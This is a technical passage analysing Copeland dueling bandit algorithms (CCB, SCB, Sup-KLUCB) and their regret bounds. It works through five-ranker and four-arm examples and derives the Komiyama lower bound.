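If the champion is a winner, the argument is simpler but gives a weaker bound. The pair has to be open, so its confidence interval contains both 1/2 and p_ij and is at least Δ_ij wide. The plain gap Δ_ij therefore limits how many times a winner duels arm j.

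The same reasoning shows that the algorithm never compares a non-winner with itself while the intervals are correct. A non-winner has at least L_C + 1 losses, of which at most L_C are confirmed, so some arm that beats it is still available. That arm's optimistic estimate against the non-winner is above 1/2, while the non-winner's estimate against itself is 1/2.

This step assumes that arm k was available, which is true when CCB picks an opponent from all the arms. When CCB picks from a shortlist or tests a random listed pair, arm k may not be on the list, and the argument then gives only the plain gap. The printed proof doesn't treat these rounds separately, so it doesn't fully prove the refined gap for a listed opponent that beats arm i by less than Δ*_i. The effect is probably small, because the lists tend to contain the arms with the quickest wins. The dependence on K holds either way.

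### The proof: from K² to K

Adding up the limits over all pairs gives regret of order K² log T, the same as for SAVAGE and PBR but with a better dependence on the gaps. The opponent lists remove a factor of K.

Zoghi and colleagues show that from some round T_δ on, with probability at least 1 − δ, every non-winner's list contains exactly L_C + 1 arms that really beat it, and that the lists no longer change. After that, a non-winner that becomes champion has at most L_C confirmed losses, so at least one arm on its list is still open. Half the time, CCB takes the opponent from the list. Each arm on the list can duel the champion only about 4α ln T / (Δ*_i)² times, so the non-winner can be champion in at most about

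2(L_C + 1) × 4α ln T / (Δ*_i)²

rounds, plus a smaller term for chance variation in how often CCB uses the list. The number of arms K does not appear in this expression. Adding it up over the non-winners, of which there are fewer than K, gives order K(L_C + 1) log T.

The length L_C + 1 is the shortest that works. With only L_C opponents on the list, all of them could have confirmed wins while the non-winner was still champion, leaving nothing on the list to test. A longer list would require more comparisons.

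The remaining regret comes from rounds in which the champion is a winner and the opponent is not. There are C winners with at most K opponents each, so this part is of order KC log T.

The lists do not improve the bound when there are few arms. With five arms, a non-winner has only four possible opponents, and the bound for a list of two also counts four because of its factor of two. For the five rankers, the list bound is slightly worse once the gaps are included, since the inverse squared refined gaps add up to about 17,100 with lists and 14,400 without. The lists help once K − 1 is well above 2(L_C + 1). With 136 arms and L_C = 1, the count for each non-winner drops from 135 to 4.

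### The regret bound

The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CCB's regret after T rounds is at most

A₁ + A₂ √(ln T) + A₃ ln T,

where A₁ and A₂ do not depend on T. The constant A₃, which Zoghi and colleagues write as A^(3), is the sum of two parts:

- 1/Δ_ij² for every pair of a winner i and a non-winner j,
- 2(L_C + 1)/(Δ*_i)² for every non-winner i.

Let Δ be the smallest gap that appears in either part. Replacing every gap by Δ and rounding up the number of terms gives the simpler leading term

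2K(C + L_C + 1) ln T / Δ².

The smallest gap in the whole matrix, Δ_min, appears in the leading term only if it is between a winner and a non-winner or is one of the Δ*_i. Unlike SAVAGE and PBR, CCB also doesn't require T in advance.

The derivation requires the factor 4α from the limit on each pair, but the printed constant A₃ omits it. Including it makes the leading term about twice as large at α = 0.51 and four times as large at α = 1. This changes the worked numbers below but not how the regret grows.

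The additive term A₁ covers the period before T_δ, when CCB's lists may still be wrong. Zoghi and colleagues give it as order K², because every pair can reach its own limit during that period. Strictly, it also contains a factor of ln T_δ, which grows slowly with K.

The smallest gap, Δ_min, affects T_δ because CCB may need 4α ln T / Δ_min² duels of a pair to expose a wrong entry, and the random tests reach that pair with a probability of only about 1 in 4K(L_C + 1) per round. For the five rankers, with α = 1 and δ = 0.1, T_δ is about 750 million rounds, and 97% of that comes from the term with Δ_min. The smallest gap affects the regret bound much less, because A₁ contains only the logarithm of T_δ, which is about 20. This makes A₁ about 9 million.

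As with RUCB, the usual setting of α is poorly suited to the proof. For five arms and δ = 0.1, the intervals are guaranteed to be correct only after 750 rounds at α = 1 and about 10²⁰⁶ rounds at α = 0.51. Zoghi and colleagues' bound on the expected regret requires α above 1. At or below 1, the average time until the intervals become correct is infinite, because in rare runs they stay wrong for a very long time.

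### Five rankers, worked through

For the five rankers, C = 3 and L_C = 1. The closest pair of a winner and a non-winner is arms 3 and 4, at 0.004, and the refined gaps of arms 4 and 5 are 0.029 and 0.018. So Δ = 0.004, and the simple constant is

2 × 5 × (3 + 1 + 1) / 0.004² = 3,125,000.

The finer constant A₃ uses each pair's own gap:

| Source | Contribution to A₃ |
|---|---|
| Arm 1 against arms 4 and 5 | 4,300 |
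| Arm 2 against arms 4 and 5 | 1,800 |
| Arm 3 against arm 4 | 62,500 |
| Arm 3 against arm 5 | 6,900 |
| Arm 4 as champion | 4,800 |
| Arm 5 as champion | 12,300 |
| Total | about 92,600 |

The simple constant is 34 times as large as the finer one. Counting 50 terms instead of the actual 14 accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and treating every gap as 0.004 accounts for the remaining factor of 9.4.

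Even the finer constant gives no useful bound for a run of a million rounds. Multiplied by ln T, it is 1.28 million, but regret on the smaller scale is at most 1 per round, so total regret cannot exceed a million. Including the missing factor 4α weakens the bound further. With that factor and α = 1, the leading term at 100 million rounds is about 6.8 million, or 7% of the number of rounds.

Two thirds of A₃ comes from a single pair, arms 3 and 4. CCB treats all three winners alike, so it makes arm 3 champion about as often as arms 1 and 2 and keeps testing it against arm 4. Since the outcome of that comparison doesn't affect arms 1 and 2, a learner that settled on arm 1 could avoid all of this regret. Komiyama and colleagues later proved that the dependence on C is unnecessary.

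### How many winners there can be

Without ties, C is at most 2L_C + 1, so the factor C + L_C + 1 can be bounded in terms of L_C alone. Each of the C(C − 1)/2 pairs of winners gives one of them a loss, and each winner has only L_C losses. The same count shows that at most 2d + 1 arms can lose to d or fewer others.

The leading term is therefore at most 2K(3L_C + 2) ln T / Δ², which does not depend on C. A problem can have many winners only if each loses to many other options. For example, ten winners must each lose to at least five. With a Condorcet winner, the factor C + L_C + 1 is 2.

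A small number of winners does not guarantee a small L_C. Five arms can have scores of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, with a single winner that loses once. In a larger problem, a single winner may lose to nearly half the other arms. L_C can't exceed (K − 1)/2, because the average arm loses half its pairs and a winner can't do worse than average. If L_C is close to that bound, K(L_C + 1) is of order K² again. The claim that CCB's regret grows as K log T therefore assumes that L_C stays small as K grows.

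The simple factor, 2K(C + L_C + 1), overstates the difficulty when there are very many winners. In the search-engine cycle of A, B and C, every arm is a winner and the factor is 30, but A₃ is zero because there are no non-winners to sum over.

### Ties

Zoghi and colleagues assume that there are no ties. They consider this harmless for search engines because two complex, highly engineered rankers are unlikely to be exactly equal. The limit on duels per pair requires only that no winner ties with a non-winner and that every non-winner has more losses than every winner.

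An exact tie between arms 4 and 5 would meet both conditions. CCB would never find a winner between them, but it doesn't need to, and the refined gap with arm 4 as champion would still be 0.029.

If arms 3 and 4 were tied instead, arm 3 would have only two wins, so arms 1 and 2 would be the only Copeland winners. But arm 3 would still have only one loss, the same as the winners. CCB counts an open pair as a possible win, and a tied pair stays open apart from occasional false alarms, so arm 3's optimistic score would stay at 3, level with arms 1 and 2. CCB would choose arm 3 as champion in about a third of rounds and mostly duel it against arm 4. Each of those duels has a regret of 0.75 on the larger scale, so regret would grow by about 0.25 per round indefinitely, as it does for RUCB on the original five rankers. At the actual gap of 0.004, CCB eventually settles the pair.

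### Measured values of C, L_C and Δ

C and L_C were small compared with K in Zoghi and colleagues' random sets of rankers, and two later samples show typical values. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) drew one set of 16 and one of 32 from the same rankers, neither with a Condorcet winner. The set of 16 had three winners and the set of 32 had two, and each winner lost to only one arm. In the set of 32, A₃ has 180 terms, compared with 990 if every non-winner had to face every other arm. These numbers are encouraging, but they all come from one dataset and one model of how users click.

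Zoghi and colleagues also measured how much the bound improves when it uses Δ instead of Δ_min. For the full matrix of 136 rankers, Δ²/Δ_min² is 1,419, so Δ is about 38 times the smallest gap. For smaller sets of rankers, the average Δ²/Δ_min² is in the tens of thousands.

For the five rankers, the ratio is only (0.004/0.003)², or 1.8. The large averages probably come partly from a few sets in which Δ_min is almost zero. The smallest of 9,180 measured gaps is also probably well below the standard error of the estimates, so its exact size is mostly noise. The ratio of 1,419 is therefore rough, but the advantage is real, because the closest pair in a large matrix is usually two arms whose order doesn't matter.

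CCB's improved leading constant can still be large. Komiyama and colleagues calculated it for 10,000 random sets of 16 rankers and got an average of 880,000, more than 1,000 times the smallest constant that any strongly consistent learner can have.

### The five-arm experiment

Zoghi and colleagues compared CCB with RUCB, SAVAGE, PBR, RankEl and a second algorithm of their own on a problem with five rankers and no Condorcet winner. They simulated each duel by drawing its result from the probabilities in the preference matrix. In runs of up to 100 million duels, CCB had the lowest regret of the six algorithms.

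At the rate of about 0.25 per round estimated earlier, RUCB's regret would pass 1.2 million, the top of the plot, before round five million and reach 25 million by the end. CCB's curve stays on the plot, so its regret finished under 1.2 million, far below the upper bound in its theorem. The run ended well before the 750 million rounds after which the proof can rely on the opponent lists, so the experiment is evidence for the algorithm but not for the K log T part of the analysis.

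The comparison with SAVAGE, PBR and RankEl is harder to interpret. These algorithms require the run length T as an input, so the researchers set each algorithm's failure probability to 1/T and made separate runs for each length. SAVAGE had lower regret in the runs of 20 million duels than in those of 10 million, so chance differences between runs were large enough to hide the effect of doubling the length.

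In another experiment, with five rankers that do have a Condorcet winner, CCB did slightly better than RUCB. The researchers attribute this to the opponent lists, but the proof gives the lists no advantage with five arms, so the better choice of opponents may matter more. Problems with a Condorcet winner are much easier. In the five-ranker matrix with a Condorcet winner that Wu and Liu print, the best arm wins by 0.035 to 0.265, and A₃ is about 2,800, which is 1/33 of its value for the five rankers without one.

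Wu and Liu also reran CCB on the five rankers without a Condorcet winner, averaging over 500 runs with α = 0.51. One of their own algorithms had less than a tenth of CCB's regret.

A test with five arms can't show CCB's main weakness, the additive term of order K². Zoghi and colleagues give the example of Bing, which ran about 200 experiments at a time. With K = 200, K ln T stays below K² until ln T reaches 200, or about 10⁸⁷ rounds. They designed their second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, to remove this term, but its bound depends on Δ_min.

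## 2015: a learner for hundreds of arms

With 500 arms there are 124,750 pairs, so a million duels allow only about eight per pair. That is too few for CCB to tell which arm of a pair is better. Even if one arm won all eight, CCB's optimistic estimate of the loser's chance of winning would be 0.94 (at α = 0.51), far above 1/2.

An arm without confirmed losses has the highest possible optimistic score, so nearly all 500 arms take turns as champion early in the run. If L_C = 1, two confirmed losses rule an arm out, but CCB has no information about which of the 499 opponents beat it. CCB's optimistic estimates tend to be highest for the opponents it has tried least, so it tries them all. The shortlists can't speed this up, because CCB fills them from confirmed wins. This stage produces the additive K² term in CCB's bound.

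Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), the second algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, estimates one number per arm instead of one per pair.

### From duels to ordinary payouts

Arm i's normalized Copeland score is the probability that it beats an opponent j picked at random from the other K − 1 arms, where beating j means p_ij > 1/2. Arm 1 of the five rankers beats three of its four opponents, so its score is 0.75.

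SCB uses this to give each arm a reward. It draws a random opponent, duels the pair until it can determine which arm beats the other with error probability at most δ/K², and records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The rewards of arm i then average to its normalized score, apart from rare errors. This turns the problem into an ordinary multi-armed bandit with K arms, for which good algorithms already existed.

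SCB needs the whole series of duels. If it recorded the result of a single duel, the payouts would average out to the arm's mean chance of winning a duel, which ranks the arms differently from the Copeland score. Arms 2 and 3 have the same Copeland score, but their mean chances are 0.517 and 0.504.

### Eliminating arms

To find the arm with the highest average payout, SCB repeats three steps, starting with all K arms.

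1. It collects one more payout for every remaining arm.
2. For each arm, it works out which scores are compatible with the payouts so far. After t payouts with average m, these are all the values q for which t · d(m, q) ≤ ln(4tK/δ) + 2 ln ln t. Here d(m, q) is the KL divergence between coins of bias m and q.
3. It drops any arm whose range lies entirely below the range of another arm.

A Hoeffding interval would also be valid, but it would be too wide for the arms that matter most. Suppose K = 500, δ is one in a million, and an arm has won all of its first 400 series. The KL range for the arm's score starts at 0.925, while a Hoeffding interval with the same error allowance would start at about 0.80. Rewards that average near 1 vary very little, and the KL range takes this into account.

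The printed stopping rule doesn't work for an exact search. It requires the lower and upper ends of the ranges to agree to within an allowed error, which SCB sets to zero, but the ranges always have some width. Zoghi and colleagues' proof handles the exact case by drawing opponents without replacement, so after K − 1 series an arm has met every opponent and its score is known exactly.

### Phases that square in length

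The elimination procedure finds a winner with a chosen error probability, but a regret guarantee has to hold for a run of any length. SCB therefore works in phases, where phase r lasts T = 2^(2^r) rounds, so the first five last 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion rounds. In each phase, SCB runs the elimination with a failure probability of log T / T, then plays the arm it found against itself until the phase ends. If the elimination hasn't finished by the end of the phase, SCB stops it and starts the next phase.

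A wrong choice wastes at most about T rounds and has probability log T / T, so its expected loss is of order log T. According to the theorem, the elimination also takes a number of duels proportional to log T. Because log T doubles from one phase to the next, the loss over all phases is at most about twice the loss in the last one. The last phase's planned length may be much longer than the run, but it is at most the square of the run's length, so the logarithm at most doubles.

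If each phase were only twice as long as the last, the logarithm of the phase length would grow by a fixed amount each time, and the total regret would be of order (log T)². Squaring the length each time produces so few phases that any run of between about 66,000 and 4.3 billion rounds ends in the fifth.

### Why the total is close to linear in K

Suppose first that a single duel shows which of two arms is better. Let x_i be the share of opponents that beat arm i, which is 1 minus its score. The number of duels needed to eliminate arm i is then proportional to x_i divided by the square of the gap between its score and the winner's.

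Arms with scores near the top need the most comparisons, but there are few of them. Fewer than 4L_C arms have fewer than twice as many losses as a winner, by the same counting argument that gives C ≤ 2L_C + 1. Each needs at most K − 1 opponents, so together they need at most about 4KL_C series.

Every other arm has at least twice as many losses as a winner, so its score is at least x_i/2 below the winner's. Its contribution to the total is then proportional to at most 4/x_i. We can bound the sum of 1/x_i over these arms by grouping them by number of losses (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on). A group that starts at m losses has fewer than 4m arms, and each adds at most (K − 1)/m, so the group adds less than 4(K − 1). There are about log₂ K groups, so the sum is at most of order K log K.

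The KL ranges are essential here because, with Hoeffding intervals, each arm would need a number of samples proportional to 1/x_i², and the total could again be of order K².

Real duels are noisy, so SCB needs a series of them for each payout. A series takes on the order of log T / Δ_min² duels at worst, which leads to the bound in Zoghi and colleagues' theorem:

K(L_C + log K) log T / Δ_min².

The proof doesn't quite support this. SCB needs duels proportional to ln(1/δ) to settle a pair, and payouts per arm proportional to ln(K/δ) to eliminate arms. Since δ is close to 1/T, multiplying the two gives (log T)², but the theorem has only one logarithm. In a very long run, the number of opponents per arm reaches its maximum of K − 1, and the argument gives K² log T, the same order as testing every pair.

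### The price of random opponents

SCB has to finish each series it starts, even if the result has no effect on who wins. Among the five rankers, arm 4 faces arm 5 in about a quarter of its series, and that pair takes about 770,000 duels to settle in a run of a million. It faces arm 3 in another quarter, and that pair takes about 430,000. One reward for arm 4 takes about 300,000 duels on average, and one reward for each of the five arms takes about 680,000, so SCB would use two thirds of the run before it had a second reward for any arm.

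Zoghi and colleagues also give a finer bound that uses each pair's own gap. Let H_i be the sum of 1/Δ_ij² over all opponents of arm i, and let D_i be the amount by which arm i's normalized score falls short of the winner's, or 1/(K − 1) if that is larger. The bound is of order

(1/K) × (sum over all arms of H_i x_i / D_i²) × log T.

For the five rankers, the factor in front of log T is about 224,000, and nearly half of it comes from the pair of arms 4 and 5. CCB's constant has no term for that pair.

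An exact tie between two poor arms is worse. CCB can leave such a pair undecided, but if SCB draws it, the comparisons may continue until the phase ends.

### The experiment with 500 arms

Zoghi and colleagues built an artificial preference matrix for 500 arms in which three Copeland winners form a cycle. Each winner beats 498 arms, and the other arms have scores from 0 to 496. SCB's regret was substantially lower than CCB's. They left out SAVAGE, PBR and RankEl because those algorithms scale poorly with the number of arms.

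Both regret curves rise and then flatten abruptly. Until an algorithm has enough evidence about its first arm, it keeps dueling that arm against others, which can add up to 0.5 to the regret per round (on the smaller regret scale) even if the first arm is a winner. After that, it duels the arm against itself and the regret stops growing.

The result fits the purpose of SCB, but it comes from a single matrix of an easy kind. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) shows that, even without noise, finding all the Copeland winners can require comparing every pair, but that order K log K comparisons are enough if the top cycle has a small fixed size. The top cycle is the smallest group of arms that all beat every arm outside it, which here is the three winners.

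It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from better scaling in K. If the 497 other arms all have different scores, the sum of 1/x_i over all arms is about 4,100. In the fifth phase ln(K/δ) is about 25, so with a hidden constant of 1 the elimination would need roughly 100,000 series, or about 80% of the 124,750 pairs. At 5,000 arms, the same estimate is about 12% of the pairs. So at 500 arms, differences in how long each algorithm takes to settle a pair may matter as much as the number of pairs.

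SCB's regret depends on the smallest gap, but Zoghi and colleagues give the matrix's scores and not its gaps. Search data has many near-ties, and they don't report running SCB on their full matrix of 136 rankers. In both of their five-arm experiments, SCB did worse than CCB. They recommend CCB unless there are very many arms.

### Sup-KLUCB

*KLUCB Approach to Copeland Bandits* (Agrawal and Chaporkar, 2019) also turns the problem into an ordinary bandit, but treats each pair of arms as a single arm. Its algorithm, Sup-KLUCB, values a pair at the product of its two arms' normalized Copeland scores. The paper assumes a single Copeland winner, so this product is highest when the winner is paired with itself. In each round the algorithm plays the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the product, using a KL-based range like SCB's.

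In simulations with 3 to 36 arms and random preference matrices, Sup-KLUCB had lower regret after 100,000 rounds than RUCB. Its regret was about the same as that of Wu and Liu's Double Thompson Sampling when there were few arms, and lower when there were more.

Agrawal and Chaporkar left the regret analysis to future work. They prove that the pair with the highest value is the winner paired with itself, and rely on the known guarantee for KL-UCB, the ordinary bandit algorithm they use. But that guarantee assumes playing an arm returns a random payout whose average is that arm's value. A duel returns only a win or a loss, and Sup-KLUCB has to calculate the value of a pair from the results of many other pairs.

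Treating pairs as arms also makes the number of comparisons grow quadratically with the number of arms again. With 500 arms there are 125,250 pairs, including each arm with itself, and Sup-KLUCB starts by playing each pair once. This initial phase alone is longer than any run in the experiments.

### Combining scale with better gaps

Zoghi and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could combine SCB's scaling with CCB's better dependence on the gaps, and said they did not see how to do it. One obstacle is that SCB relies on random opponents. If it skipped close pairs, its rewards would come only from easy ones and would no longer average to the Copeland score. CCB avoids close pairs by looking for the opponents that beat an arm by the widest margins, but this requires trying every opponent at least a few times, which takes order K² duels.

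In *An Optimal Algorithm for Finding Champions in Tournament Graphs*, Beretta, Nardini and colleagues (2021) proved that finding a Copeland winner from duels without noise takes order KL_C comparisons, even for randomized algorithms that may sometimes fail. To prove that an arm is a winner, an algorithm has to find that arm's K − 1 − L_C wins and at least L_C losses for every other arm. They also gave an algorithm that matches this bound without knowing L_C. On a question-answering task where a language model judged pairs of answers, their methods were up to 13 times as fast as comparing all pairs.

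A learner could use this algorithm with noisy duels by settling each comparison with a series of duels. It would need on the order of K(L_C + 1) log T / Δ_min² duels, without the log K in SCB's bound or the extra log T in its proof. The bound would still depend on the smallest gap, because the algorithm may ask for any pair. The factor L_C can't be removed in general, and *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) proves a quadratic lower bound for some matrices whose winner beats barely half of the other arms.

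Later algorithms improved the dependence on gaps but kept an early stage that is quadratic in the number of arms. Komiyama and colleagues' algorithms duel every pair at least α√(ln t) times by round t. With α = 3, the value they use, 500 arms require about 1.6 million duels by round 100 million. Wu and Liu's regret bound for Double Thompson Sampling includes a term of order K² log log T and another of order K³. For 500 arms, K³ is 125 million before any constant factor.

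*MergeDTS* (2018) adapts Double Thompson Sampling to large numbers of arms, but its analysis assumes a Condorcet winner. In experiments, which used parameter settings that the theory doesn't cover, the algorithm also worked on some problems without such a winner. As of December 2026, no published algorithm appears to have a guarantee that combines the two advantages for Copeland winners.

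## 2016: the least regret any learner must pay

CCB's regret bound is an upper limit for one algorithm, and it doesn't show how much of that regret a better algorithm could avoid. In 2016 Komiyama and colleagues proved a lower bound for every strongly consistent learner. They defined a constant for each preference matrix and showed that the learner's regret must eventually grow at least as fast as that constant times ln T. One can compute the constant by hand for a small matrix.

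No lower bound above zero can hold for every learner, because one that always plays arm 2 against itself has zero regret on the five rankers. On matrices where arm 2 is a poor choice, that learner's regret grows in proportion to T. Strong consistency excludes it by requiring slow-growing regret on every matrix. It also excludes RUCB, which fails on some matrices with cycles.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower bound of this kind for ordinary bandits, and in 1997 Graves and Lai extended it to problems in which one choice can reveal something about the others. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, explain the general version by asking how much regret someone who already knew the true problem would still have to incur to collect data that rule out every alternative with a different best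 decision. For Copeland winners, the alternatives are matrices in which some of the pairs have the opposite winner.

### The reversals that would unseat a winner

Suppose the learner has settled on arm i₁, a Copeland winner with L_C losses. If the learner's data are misleading, i₁ may lose to some of the arms it seems to beat, and another arm, i₂, may beat some of the arms it seems to lose to. The learner has made a mistake if i₂ actually has fewer losses than i₁.

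Call a collection of pairs a reversal set if reversing all of them would put i₂ ahead of i₁. To build one, choose a number l, the losses that i₂ will have afterwards, and give i₁ one more than that. If i₂ has L losses at the moment, this means reversing

- l + 1 − L_C of the pairs that i₁ wins, and
- L − l of the pairs that i₂ loses to arms other than i₁, or one fewer if the pair of i₁ and i₂ is already among the reversed ones.

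If the second number is negative, i₂ needs no reversals of its own. The "one fewer" is there because reversing the pair of i₁ and i₂ gives i₁ a loss and also takes one away from i₂. l only has to run from L_C − 1 (or 0, if there is a Condorcet winner) to the number of losses of the best arm other than i₁, because other values produce larger sets that contain one of the sets from this range.

The paper's definition of the optimization problem, labeled (2), sets the size of the second group by the rule above, but its Lemma 1 always takes one fewer. The example with five rankers shows that the definition is right. Take arm 2 as i₁, arm 3 as i₂ and l = 0. Arm 3 already beats arm 2 and loses only to arm 1, so reversing that one pair would leave arm 3 undefeated and arm 2 no longer a winner. With the lemma's count, the reversal set would be empty, and the lemma would require a sum with no terms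 to reach ln T.

The floor rests on one condition. Let n_ij be the number of duels between arms i and j in a run of T rounds. For every reversal set P, the learner needs

Σ over the pairs (i, j) in P of d(p_ij, 1/2) · n_ij ≥ ln T,

up to a correction that becomes negligible as T grows. With one pair in P, this is the earlier requirement of about ln T / d duels. With several pairs, the chances of being misled on each of them multiply, so the terms n_ij d(p_ij, 1/2) in their exponents add up. The condition keeps the chance of being misled on all the pairs in P at once to about 1/T.

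Here the evidence on a pair (i, j) means n_ij d(p_ij, 1/2). If reversing a single pair would stop i₁ from being a winner, the evidence on that pair must reach ln T. If it takes two reversals, the evidence on the two pairs only has to add up to ln T.

### Why no learner can do with less

This probability calculation treats the numbers of duels as fixed in advance, but a learner chooses its duels as it goes. The proof handles this with a change of measure, which means calculating how probable the same run would be under a different matrix.

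Let M be the true matrix and P a reversal set for a winner i₁. Let M′ be a copy of M in which every pair in P sits slightly on the other side of 1/2. In M′, arm i₁ is not a winner. For a finished run, let Λ be the logarithm of the probability of its results under M divided by their probability under M′. Only duels of pairs in P contribute to Λ, and each of them adds d(p_ij, p′_ij) on average, where

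d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Because p′_ij is so close to 1/2, Λ is typically close to the total evidence on P. For any event A, the definition of Λ gives

P′(A) = E[exp(−Λ) · 1_A],

where P′ is probability under M′, E is the average under M, and 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. So if Λ is below (1 − ε) ln T in every run that belongs to A, then P(A) ≤ T^(1−ε) · P′(A).

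Let A be the event that i₁ is the arm the learner has played most and Λ is below (1 − ε) ln T. The most-played arm takes part in at least T/K rounds. Under M′, where i₁ is not a winner, each of those rounds adds regret. A strongly consistent learner has regret below any power of T under M′ too, so for any a > 0, P′(A) is below T^(a−1) once T is large enough. Therefore P(A) is at most T^(a−ε), which goes to zero as T grows if a < ε.

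There are finitely many reversal sets, so the same conclusion holds for all of them at once. Strong consistency also implies that, under M, the most-played arm is a Copeland winner with probability approaching 1 as the run gets longer. So, with probability approaching 1, the learner has collected nearly full evidence against every reversal set of the arm it plays most.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, compressed arguments of this type into one inequality. Their version is for ordinary bandits. For duels it becomes

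Σ over the pairs in P of d(p_ij, p′_ij) · E[n_ij] ≥ d(E[Z], E′[Z]),

where Z is any number between 0 and 1 that depends on the run, and E′ is the average under M′. Take Z to be the share of rounds that include i₁. If i₁ is the only winner, Z averages nearly 1 under M and less than T^(a−1) under M′, which makes the right-hand side almost ln T. That proves the condition for average counts in a few lines.

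The inequality is weaker when there are several winners. If i₁ appears in only a share z of the rounds on average, the right-hand side is about z ln T. The average counts can indeed fall short in this way. Suppose a learner for the five rankers tosses a coin before the run to decide whether to gather evidence for arm 1 or arm 2. Over many runs, it averages only half of the duels that arm 1 needs against arm 4 and half of those that arm 2 needs against arm 4, so its average counts don't satisfy the condition for either arm. Komiyama and colleagues state their lemma for average counts and one particular winner, which is slightly more than their proof shows. The lower bound on regret still holds, because in each run the learner incurs at least the regret needed to gather evidence for the winner that requires the least.

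### The linear program

What remains is to find the cheapest way to meet all the conditions. Let q_ij be the number of duels between i and j divided by ln T, and let r_ij be the regret of one such duel on the smaller scale. For a fixed winner i₁, the problem is to minimize

Σ over all pairs of r_ij · q_ij

subject to

- Σ over the pairs in P of d(p_ij, 1/2) · q_ij ≥ 1, for every reversal set P of i₁, and
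- 0 ≤ q_ij ≤ 1/d(p_ij, 1/2), for every pair.

The upper limit on q_ij is harmless, because a pair with full evidence already satisfies every condition in which it appears. The objective and the constraints are all linear in q, so this is a linear program. Write V(i₁) for its value. The theorem of Komiyama and colleagues states that the expected regret of a strongly consistent learner is at least

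(the smallest V(i₁) over all Copeland winners i₁) × ln T − o(ln T),

where o(ln T) stands for terms that grow more slowly than ln T.

The constraints depend on the preferences, and regret appears only in the objective. A different definition of regret therefore changes how much regret each duel adds, but not the evidence a learner needs. Duels between two winners add no regret, so the learner can use as many of them as it likes.

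### Choosing which winner to certify

The general theory of lower bounds on regret usually assumes a single best decision, as Wagenmaker and Foster do. Copeland problems often have several winners, and the learner needs to certify only one, so the theorem takes a minimum over them. Which winner the learner certifies can greatly affect its regret.

For the five rankers, the linear program is easy to solve. Each of the three winners has one loss. If the arm being certified lost one more pair, it would fall behind another winner, so it needs full evidence on all three of its wins. It also needs full evidence that the arm that beats it has a loss of its own. That last pair is always between two winners and costs nothing, as does the win over the other winner. Only the wins over arms 4 and 5 cost anything:

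| Winner to certify | Regret from beating arm 4 | Regret from beating arm 5 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 149 | 579 | 727 |
| Arm 2 | 139 | 123 | 262 |
| Arm 3 | 7,812 | 1,302 | 9,114 |

Certifying arm 3 incurs 35 times as much regret as certifying arm 2, almost entirely because arm 3 beats arm 4 by a gap of only 0.004. The lower bound on regret is 262 ln T, or about 3,600 over a million rounds.

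The plan behind this number uses four pairs. Arm 2 duels arms 1, 4 and 5, and arm 1 duels arm 3 to confirm that arm 3 does not beat every other arm. The plan takes about 58,000 duels, of which 46,000 are between winners and add no regret. Settling all ten pairs would take more than 20 times as many duels as this plan. The plan leaves out the near-ties between arms 4 and 5 and between arms 3 and 4. The near-tie between arms 3 and 4 is the main source of CCB's constant of 92,600, which is about 350 times the floor.

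Extra winners therefore don't increase the least possible regret in the way CCB's factor of C suggests. The lower bound takes a minimum over all the winners, so an extra winner gives the learner another option. It can still add to the evidence required for a particular winner, because a single reversal could let the extra winner overtake that one.

### The four-arm matrix

With the five rankers, every pair in the plan needs full evidence. Komiyama and colleagues use a smaller matrix to show how pairs can share it:

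| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Arm 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Arm 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6, so it is the Condorcet winner. Arm 2 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 4, and arm 4 beats arm 2, each with probability 0.9. Arms 2, 3 and 4 therefore have two losses each, one to arm 1 and one to another arm in the cycle.

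The two kinds of pair have very different prices. The divergence d(0.6, 1/2) is 0.0201 and d(0.9, 1/2) is 0.368.

| Kind of pair | Duels for full evidence | Regret per duel | Regret for full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 against arm 2, 3 or 4 | 49.7 ln T | 1/3 | 16.6 ln T |
| Two arms in the cycle | 2.7 ln T | 2/3 | 1.8 ln T |

Each duel inside the cycle adds twice as much regret, but it is so one-sided that repeating it until the evidence is complete adds only about a ninth as much in total.

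It takes at least two reversals to stop arm 1 from being a winner. If only its win over arm 2 were reversed, for example, both arms would have one loss and tie as winners. There are two ways to stop arm 1 from being a winner.

In one, an arm j beats arm 1 and also escapes its loss in the cycle. Then j has no losses and arm 1 has one. Write x_j for the share of full evidence on the pair of arm 1 and arm j, and y_j for the share on the cycle pair that arm j loses. Ruling this out for each arm requires

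x₂ + y₂ ≥ 1, x₃ + y₃ ≥ 1, x₄ + y₄ ≥ 1.

In the other, two arms beat arm 1. Arm 1 then has two losses, while each of those two arms has only its loss in the cycle. Ruling this out requires

x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₄ ≥ 1, x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1.

Every other reversal set contains one of these six, so it adds no further condition.

The regret, divided by ln T, is 16.6 (x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 1.8 (y₂ + y₃ + y₄). Adding up the three conditions on x alone gives x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3/2. Evidence on arm 1's pairs is expensive, so the best plan has no more of it than that. A total of exactly 3/2 forces each x_j to be 1/2, and the other three conditions then set each y_j to 1/2 as well. The result is

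16.6 × 3/2 + 1.8 × 3/2 = 27.5

with unrounded prices. Half of the full evidence on each of the six pairs is enough.

With half evidence on a pair, the chance that its results point the wrong way is about 1/√T, which is one in a thousand in a run of a million rounds. Arm 1 loses its place as the winner only if two such errors occur, and the chance of two particular ones is about one in a million, which is the 1/T that strong consistency requires. In the same run, the plan compares arm 1 with each other arm about 343 times and each pair in the cycle about 19 times, for a total regret of about 380.

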